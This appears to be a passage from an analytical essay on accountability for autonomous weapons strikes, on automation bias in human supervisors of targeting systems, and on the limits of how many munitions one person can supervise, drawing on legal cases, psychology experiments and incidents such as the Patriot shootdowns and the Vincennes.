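A state can also be responsible before any harm occurs. Boutin argues that a government breaches its duty of diligence if it keeps developing a system after learning that the system cannot comply with the law.

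These claims belong to states, so the driver's family needs a government willing to bring one and an international court with jurisdiction over both sides. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. If the truck driver's government were an ally of the attacking state, or too weak to press the claim, his family might get nothing.

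### Suing the manufacturer

Relatives of people killed on the airliner also sued in the United States, against both the American government and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system, Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both.

Americans can normally sue their government for negligence, but Congress made an exception for claims arising from wartime combat. The judges reasoned that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against. They protected the manufacturers too, because holding the companies liable would have created the duty that Congress meant to exclude.

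Military suppliers have another defence, which applies outside combat as well. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

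In the 30% case, this defence probably protects a maker that disclosed the error rate, provided the specifications were precise enough. That condition may be hard to meet with a learned classifier. A contract can require the munition to find 95% of armoured vehicles without saying how the network should recognise them. A court might then decide that the government had approved a required result but not a design.

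The family's best argument against the *Boyle* defence is the malfunction, because a munition with a flawed chip does not conform to its specifications. But under American law, the combat exception, as the court applied it in *Koohi*, would probably still defeat the claim, even though ordinary product liability would be most useful in this kind of case.

Criminal charges against engineers face different obstacles. Bo (2025) leaves open when a programmer could have committed or contributed to a war crime, since years may pass between writing the code and the strike. A court would have to ask what the programmer could foresee, and if the system is opaque, even the causal link might be impossible to prove. GIGA says regulatory discussions have largely neglected the potential liability of technology companies.

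### Which cases leave a gap

The table adds a fourth version, in which nobody measured how often the munition mistakes lorries for armour on this kind of terrain. The verdicts in the table are estimates because, according to Bo, no court had tried a war crimes case involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system by May 2025.

| Version of the strike | Commander before the ICC | Commander before a court that accepts recklessness | Negligence under military law | State responsibility |
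|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Guilty | Guilty | Available, but too mild | Yes |
| Known 30% error rate | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably | Probably |
| Error rate nobody measured | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she suspected the danger | Depends on whose duty it was to test | Probably, if testing was feasible |
| Unforeseeable malfunction | Not guilty | Not guilty | No | Disputed |

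Nobody can be punished for the malfunction, and probably nobody deserves to be. But the driver's family has suffered the same loss as in the deliberate case, and may have no one to claim compensation from.

In the 30% case, someone knowingly imposed a serious risk on civilians but may go unpunished, because whether that is a war crime depends on the court. Punishment is even less likely when the error rate was never measured, because the people most at fault may be officials who never ordered an attack.

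### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 to deal with such cases through "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, often without proof of a guilty mind. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons even if no one had acted wilfully. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, regardless of the weapon used or whether the attack was lawful.

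The broader version would cover the malfunction. The family would need to show only that the state's munition hit the truck, not who was careless or why the software accepted the truck as a target. Boutin describes a similar option, strict liability, which international lawyers have developed for lawful but hazardous activities, such as those that risk pollution across borders. Under strict liability, the party that chose to take the risk pays for the resulting harm.

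The proposal's greatest weakness is that states would have to accept it. Boutin says that strict liability for military AI would require new rules, and the countries that expect to use these weapons most would expect to pay the most compensation. The Lieber Institute's article adds that state immunity, which generally prevents one country's courts from trying another country, is often an obstacle to such claims. Even when a case goes ahead, the evidence, such as where an army's munitions flew, may be secret. A treaty could waive immunity, but it could not easily make an army disclose that evidence.

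Money may also be the wrong remedy. In 2015 Human Rights Watch objected to no-fault compensation for harm by autonomous weapons, because paying victims does not assign blame or recognise that someone wronged them. A rich state might also treat the payments as a cost of fighting. This is a good objection to replacing prosecutions with war torts, but a weaker one to using both, particularly for a malfunction, where there is nobody to prosecute.

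Liability limited to autonomous weapons could encourage armies to use human-operated weapons even when those would harm more civilians. Suppose a gunner would hit ten civilian trucks and an autonomous munition would hit five. If the army had to pay only for the munition's mistakes, it would save money by using the gunner. Crootof's broader version avoids this by making states liable for both, but it would place a much greater burden on them.

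### What happened after Kunduz

Existing law rarely punishes human mistakes either. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had reportedly seized. According to the US military's investigation, published in April 2016, the coordinates they had received led their sensors to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. The hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the crew had taken off without that list.

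The military disciplined 16 people, with penalties including reprimands and removal from command. It concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but it brought no criminal charges because it considered the attack unintentional and therefore not a war crime.

Like the munition, the crew mistakenly attacked something that seemed to match a description of the target. A charge of deliberately attacking civilians would have failed for much the same reason as in the truck case. Bo (2025) accepts that courts have heard few cases about such unlawful attacks. She blames a legal framework aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are inevitable.

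Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argues that autonomous weapons therefore create a problem only if they leave a larger accountability gap than human soldiers do. If the munition hits five trucks where gunners would have hit ten, and nobody is prosecuted in either case, fewer deaths go unpunished. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he would permit such a weapon only in situations where it complies with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state to prove that it does. He thinks this may happen soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities.

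Bo replies that the existing gap is a failing, and that lawyers shouldn't use it to excuse a new one. She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison cleanly, because human and machine errors feed into each other and good statistics on human targeting mistakes are lacking. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that armies have data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those data are useful, but they don't show how often a crew would mistake this kind of lorry for armour on this road. Heller is right that a human error is no better for the person it kills, but his test depends on a measurement that armies may not have.

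Autonomy changes whom an army can discipline. At Kunduz, investigators could compare what the crew and their commanders did that night with the rules they were supposed to follow. In the truck case, the commander may have followed every rule, and some of the people whose earlier decisions mattered would be civilians whom the army cannot discipline.

But autonomy could make some convictions easier. An army probably doesn't know how often a particular gunship crew misidentifies buildings, but it can measure a munition's error rate before launch. A test report signed by the commander would be strong evidence of what she knew.

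Where guilt depends on being aware of a risk, an army may prefer not to have a report on a weapon's error rate. An officer who never sees the error rate is safer from prosecution than one who does, and so are the superiors who decided not to measure it. Negligence law can apply to people who should have found out, but in most armies their fellow officers decide whether to bring a case.

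## Why supervisors miss machine errors

An army that knows its munition sometimes misidentifies lorries as armoured vehicles may rely on a supervisor to catch those errors. The supervisor can miss them even with a clear picture, a working abort command and enough time to use it. The usual explanation is *automation bias*, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's output when it deserves more trust than their own judgment. Researchers disagree about which error is more common among soldiers.

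### How the machine's answer replaces the search for evidence

A supervisor may start by checking every label against the video. Checking takes effort and almost never changes anything, because the labels are nearly always right. His attention drifts, and after a while he relies on the label instead of checking the video. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, defined automation bias in similar terms, as using an automated cue in place of a vigilant search for information.

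In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe two explanations for why people miss machine errors: they save mental effort wherever they can, or they trust the machine too much because of its reputation or past performance. Each may be true in different conditions. In early experiments where the contrary evidence was easy to see, people who believed that computers decide better than humans were much more likely to follow bad advice. The researchers thought that attention and effort would matter more when the evidence was harder to find.

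Automation bias affects professionals too. In a 1992 flight simulator study, pilots with an engine fire received an automated checklist prompt to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% did so although their instruments showed otherwise. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Giving a supervisor only one thing to watch may not solve the problem, since medical studies have found automation bias in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

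Greater reliability tends to make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more reliable weapon can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that one munition picks the wrong target in 10% of attacks and its wary supervisor catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of attacks go wrong. Another munition picks the wrong target in only 1% of attacks, but its supervisor has relaxed after a long run of correct target identifications and catches just 30% of the errors, so 0.7% of attacks go wrong. If unfamiliar terrain then raises the second munition's error rate to 10% and its supervisor stays relaxed, 7% of attacks will go wrong.

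### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Psychologists distinguish errors of *commission*, in which a person follows a wrong output, from errors of *omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues add a distinction based on what the person knew. In *weak* automation bias, people don't consult contrary evidence that is readily available. In *strong* automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The truck's supervisor could go wrong in any of these ways:

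| | Weak: he doesn't look | Strong: he looks and defers |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | He accepts the label "armoured vehicle" without glancing at the video | He sees a tarpaulin and a family in the cab, but assumes the sensors have detected armour underneath |
| Omission | No warning about civilians appears, so he doesn't check the wider camera view | He sees people beside the road, but assumes the software would have warned him if they were in danger |

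If the munition attacks unless someone aborts, a supervisor can make an error of commission by doing nothing, because letting the attack proceed means following the machine's wrong label.

Jovchevski and colleagues think weak bias is plausibly a form of negligence. Strong bias troubles them more, because the supervisor gives the machine's output more authority than his own judgment, even though he is there to exercise that judgment. Strong bias could also complicate a prosecution, because a supervisor who sincerely thought the software was more reliable than he was may never have concluded that the truck was civilian.

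It is sometimes rational for a supervisor to trust a machine over his own eyes. Suppose he can tell lorries from armour 80% of the time, his mistakes are independent of the software's, and the munition has accepted an object that looks to him like a lorry. On the test range described earlier, where half of all objects were targets, 475 of every 480 accepted objects were real targets. His doubt lowers the probability that this one is a target from 99% to about 96%, so the software is still probably right. In the field, with 20 targets among 1,000 objects, his doubt lowers the probability from 66% to about 33%, and he should believe his eyes.

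Only the scarcity of targets differs between these cases, and the supervisor may not know how scarce they are. His eyesight and the software's error rates stay the same. If he learned on the range to trust the software over his own judgment, that lesson would be correct there, but following it elsewhere could kill people. Even on the range, a 4% chance of hitting a family might be reason enough to abort.

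### The opposite mistake

People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still performs better than they do. They also tend to be more reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as in a decision to kill.

Algorithm aversion can be dangerous, even though a distrustful supervisor will abort more attacks. If the software correctly labels a vehicle as an ambulance and the supervisor dismisses the label because last week's was wrong, the patients could die. And if he aborts a sound attack, his army may shell the road instead.

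Low trust in a machine counts as aversion only if the machine warranted more trust, and many experiments do not establish that it did.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. The participants were 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

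After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. They had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft before answering. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

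People changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. They changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even an unfinished algorithm is better than a partly trained person.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with slightly more than the lowest level of AI background were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. According to their model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which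 people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they trusted the AI too much. A supervisor should change a wrong answer after good advice. The top end of the curve is also uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

### Cadets against civilians

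In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper gives several rates for the two groups, which measure different things:

| What the rate measures | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after any advice, right or wrong, from a human or an AI | 14% | 23% |
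| "Baseline switching", with no explanation of what it is a share of | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which the person changed to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 14% and 23% are shares of all answers on which people received advice. The 6.5% and 11.6% are about half as large, so they may cover only some of the same changes, but the paper doesn't specify which ones. The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it counts only cases where the AI could have misled someone, in rounds where people could see enough to check the advice.

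Even those rates understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because it could only mislead people whose first answer was right. During practice, the civilians had identified 52% of aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, while the cadets had identified 77%. If both groups did as well in the test, civilians whose first answer was right gave in to wrong AI advice about a third of the time, and cadets about a tenth.

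Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Some of the civilians' apparent automation bias in the experiment may therefore have been sensible. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets changed their answers about as often after human advice (6.1%) as after AI advice (6.5%), so they may have been harder to persuade in general. But they paid attention to how the adviser was described, changing 8.5% of answers when they were told it was well tested and 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the adviser described as well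 tested was no more accurate than the other. People who trust an official description will be misled if it is wrong or incomplete, as our commander was when her summary left out that the tests had taken place in a desert.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of easier rounds with AI advice, far more often than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. The cadets did 516 such rounds, and the AI was right in about 258 of them. The paper counts nearly nine in ten of those, 229, as aversion. Cadets who scored 77% in practice are unlikely to have started with a wrong answer that often. In most of the 229 rounds, the cadet probably already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

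The comparison cannot show that military training made the difference. The cadets were students, not serving officers, and had volunteered from a group of 529. They all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. They also took the test three years after the civilians, and chatbots had become widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' education, including their courses on AI, but say they cannot prove this. Their statistics give little support to the idea that the AI courses helped, because people's scores for AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets or civilians.

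The test also took only about 12 minutes and included no errors of omission. It cannot show how attentive a cadet would be in the fifth hour of a shift if the software had been right every time.

### Soldiers who trusted the machine too little

Two other military experiments, published in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no sign of excessive trust. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

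Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, fairly criticizes lawyers and ethicists for often assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence. His sample is also much larger and more relevant than the sample of cadets. He found that soldiers trusted the machine less than a human source, but this does not show that they would catch its mistakes. A supervisor could approve fewer of the machine's strikes overall and still miss most of the wrong ones. If a few extra details are enough to restore trust, they might also restore it in bad recommendations.

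In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia filmed scenes through the sights of a simulated remote gun. A stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera, for example, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

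Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. The trainees had room to improve, because in one set of scenes they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. A supervisor looking at a blurred shape has less evidence to check the label against than the trainees, who could see the stranger for themselves.

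### The Patriot shootdowns

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
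2. The battery sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself. It got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the two airmen knowing.
3. A symbol on the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq had. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training focused on recognising generic threats and included little about false alarms.

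On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). A Pentagon advisory board later reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found, according to MIT Technology Review, that the army had run the batteries largely automatically and had trained their operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq's attacks were not on that scale.

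Jovchevski and colleagues cite both shootdowns as cases of automation bias and say the operators complied with the system despite noticing that some displays were wrong. The British summary mentions no such warning signs in the Tornado case. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The battery had also not received one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

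Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an operator shows automation bias only if they could have consulted contrary evidence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado seem to have had very little. They relied on the machine more than it deserved because their army had told them to. Kahn and colleagues similarly say that senior officers are at fault when procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm too much. The inquiry supports this reading, since it listed the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of flight routes as contributory factors.

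### The *Vincennes*

The crew of the *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, made the opposite mistake. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the US investigation found that the crew misinterpreted the system's data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. They mistook an aircraft climbing slowly along a civilian route for a fighter diving towards the ship.

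The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed by comparing it with the investigation:

| | First official account | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside it |

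Crew members also reported a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings show that the airliner sent a different signal throughout, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Another nearby American warship, the *Sides*, identified the plane as non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can cause deaths. They write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. But according to the newspaper's account of the investigation, the crew misread numbers on a screen, and nothing in it suggests that they distrusted Aegis. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and seem to have seen what they expected to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*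 adds that the investigation faulted an officer for passing information to the captain without adequately checking it. The captain therefore based his decision on what people told him about the data.

The crew needed a display that made a climb hard to mistake for a dive, or someone calm enough to read it again. Calling their mistake aversion would wrongly suggest that they needed to trust the machine more, when they already believed that its data showed a diving fighter.

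Both crews believed they were about to come under attack, and they could have been killed if they had waited. The supervisor of a munition flying over distant farmland is not in that danger, so he has less reason to fire in haste but also less to keep him alert.

### What expertise and training change

A review of studies on civilian decision-support software suggests that laboratory experiments exaggerate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept the computer's answer to save time. Three studies of professionals doing realistic work found much weaker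 evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested professionals on tasks from their own field.

Results from the general public may not apply to soldiers, but expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from missing machine errors. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine were experts doing a realistic task, and in a later aviation study, experienced pilots were more prone than novices to errors of omission. A 2023 study found that wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. Years of work with a reliable system may teach people how to do the job, but also that they seldom need to check the system.

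Training can push people toward too much trust or too little. The army's training made Patriot crews more trusting than they should have been. The Australian trainees received a general warning and made no measurable use of the software even when it was right. General advice to trust or distrust the machine is of limited use, because supervisors need to know when it is likely to be wrong.

The truck's supervisor would have benefited from knowing that the software often confused covered lorries with armour. An instructor could have shown him fifty examples in an afternoon, mixed with real troop carriers, and told him each time whether he was right. This might have made him suspicious when the software labelled that kind of shape as armour, though he would still have had a blurred image and only six seconds. Such training is possible only if testers have found the weakness and passed it on.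 The army would also have to repeat the training whenever it updated the classifier, since a new version may make different mistakes.

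## How speed and numbers limit supervision

Even a supervisor who knows exactly when to doubt the software will not see the truck that one munition is diving at if he is watching another munition's video. The Pentagon's 2005 plan for unmanned aircraft already called for one operator to control several of them. How many a person can handle depends on times that researchers can measure, so an army can estimate the limit before it fields a weapon.

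### How many machines one person can run

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run at once *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the supervisor can attend to four others, so he can run 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones.

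Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide the time a machine is active by the interaction time, without adding one. The two formulas agree if the machine keeps working while the person attends to it. If the machine stops and waits, their formula gives four drones in this example.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the fleet, because the supervisor has to work out which machine needs attention next and remember what it was doing. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a new display for drone fleets, points out that this is harder when the information is split among camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. If running five drones raises the attention each one needs from 30 to 40 seconds, the supervisor can manage only four.

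With weapons, it is hard to decide what counts as acceptable neglect. Our munition can search and attack for two hours without help, so if the only aim is to finish the mission, one person could "supervise" hundreds. If the aim is to protect the truck driver, the supervisor can safely ignore a munition only until it finds something to attack, and he can't know when that will be. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless we also know what the supervisor is supposed to prevent.

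The basic formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that the supervisor always notices. Cummings and Mitchell drop that assumption by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, an average wait of 30 seconds cuts the number of drones from five to three.

To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Allowing for waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The drop was 36% even when the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Most of the waiting happened because people hadn't noticed that a drone needed their attention.

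In one version, the computer warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them, but people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tested each version, so the percentages are rough.

### Approvals as a queue

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that software proposes ten targets a minute, a person must approve each one, and a proper review takes 20 seconds. The person can review only three targets a minute, so the other seven must wait, be dropped or be approved unread.

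If the unreviewed proposals wait, 420 will have piled up after an hour. Clearing them would take another two hours and 20 minutes even if no more arrived, and many of the vehicles would have moved by then. Dropping them is safest for civilians but means the army misses real targets, so the supervisor will feel pressure to review faster. At six seconds each he can keep up, and the log will record human approval for every strike. If the weapon attacks unless someone vetoes, the seven strikes he doesn't reach each minute go ahead.

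The army could add reviewers. Four would be busy 83% of the time and five 67%. Five is the better choice because Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse when busy more than 70% of the time. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

Queueing theory suggests one reason. If proposals arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of 20 seconds, a standard model gives the average wait before a single reviewer starts on a proposal:

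average wait = 20 seconds × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time that the reviewer is busy.

| Proposals per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 2.1 | 70% | 47 seconds |
| 2.4 | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 3 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the rate from 2.1 to 2.7 proposals a minute, an increase of less than a third, nearly quadruples the wait. A team with enough staff for an ordinary day could fall far behind on the first day of an offensive.

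### When the impact comes first

Extra reviewers shorten a queue, but they can't help if a single attack is over too quickly. Suppose the munition recognises the truck from 300 metres away and dives at 50 metres per second, so it hits in six seconds. The supervisor takes two seconds to turn to the right screen, eight to make out what is under the tarpaulin and one to press the abort button, and the signal takes another second to arrive. That makes 12 seconds, so he would be too late even if he had only one munition to watch.

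The supervisor could abort in four seconds if he skipped the eight he needs to understand the picture, but then he would have to abort every attack or guess. He has time to intervene but not to deliberate, and some proposed standards for human control differ on whether he must have time for both. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 JURIST commentary, lists "sufficient time" for intervention and "sufficient time for deliberation" among the options in the academic debate.

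### What happened when people supervised many machines

Early experiments suggested a low limit on how many robots one person can control. In Olsen and Wood's simulated searches, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In other simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, people controlled between one and 12 aircraft.

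The best evidence against a low fixed limit on how many drones a pilot can supervise comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), in which pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated drones for an hour at a time. Their overall workload did not differ significantly between sessions with 25 to 30 drones in the air and sessions with 80 to 100, and they stayed well aware of the situation. The researchers conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

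But Wing's drones handle most unexpected events automatically. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, which don't become more frequent when more drones are flying, and nobody had to judge each drone's decisions. The study also had very few pilots (one chart of the busiest condition covers six), so it could easily have missed a real difference.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In a 2021 military exercise in a mock town at a US Army base, one person in a virtual-reality headset commanded roughly a hundred or more drones and ground robots, some of them simulated. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every few seconds, mostly from body sensors, but used a model for visual workload, which the sensors could not measure. They classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload.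 Only two people took turns as commander, and both had helped to develop the system.

The commander mostly ordered groups of robots to do tasks such as surveying a building. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, and the robots read each tag and looked up what it represented. The exercise shows that one person can direct a hundred robots, but it didn't require anyone to judge many doubtful targets.

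Sudden changes in the number of drones can also make supervision harder. In an online study, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours and had to report the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. They were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip, but smaller changes made little difference. Software could easily report a missing drone, as the researchers note, so the task only measures how well people keep track. A supervisor who suddenly had to take over a colleague's munitions might have similar difficulty.

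An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post argues that a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is clearly in control, but that with 50 or 100 drones the role is more symbolic than real. The soldier's control also depends on how often each drone proposes a target. If each review takes 20 seconds, five drones that each propose a target every ten seconds would overwhelm him, while 50 that each propose one an hour would keep him busy only 28% of the time.

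### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI decision-support system for targeting, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. It marks possible targets for analysts, then passes the ones they choose up the chain of command for approval.

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Probasco's team interviewed people who had worked on the system and watched one exercise. The report compares efficiency but gives no rate of mistaken targets. The units fired at practice targets, so the exercises also couldn't show how 20 people would cope with civilians on the roads.

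Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 divided these equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites US Central Command for a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports a similar pace of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

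The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have vetted many of the targets before the war. Even if each target took one person an hour to review, 125 people could review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, called the time for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but the article gives no figure. The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to discuss the system's performance, according to Newsmax. By late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry into the first day's strike on a school in Minab. The pace is a good reason to ask how many people reviewed the targets and for how long, but it doesn't prove that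 they rushed.

### Why missile defence accepts a veto

A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and appears on radar 21 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If dozens arrive together, no crew can approve each interception. The Jerusalem Post explains that, for Israel's Iron Dome, people decide beforehand what counts as a threat and when to fire, and the system applies those rules.

Cummings and Mitchell write that high levels of automation often work best for tasks that need no flexible judgment and in which the system is unlikely to fail. Intercepting rockets comes close to this. A rocket is a threat because of its path, which radar can measure. Delay could kill the crew, while a needless interception often wastes only an interceptor.

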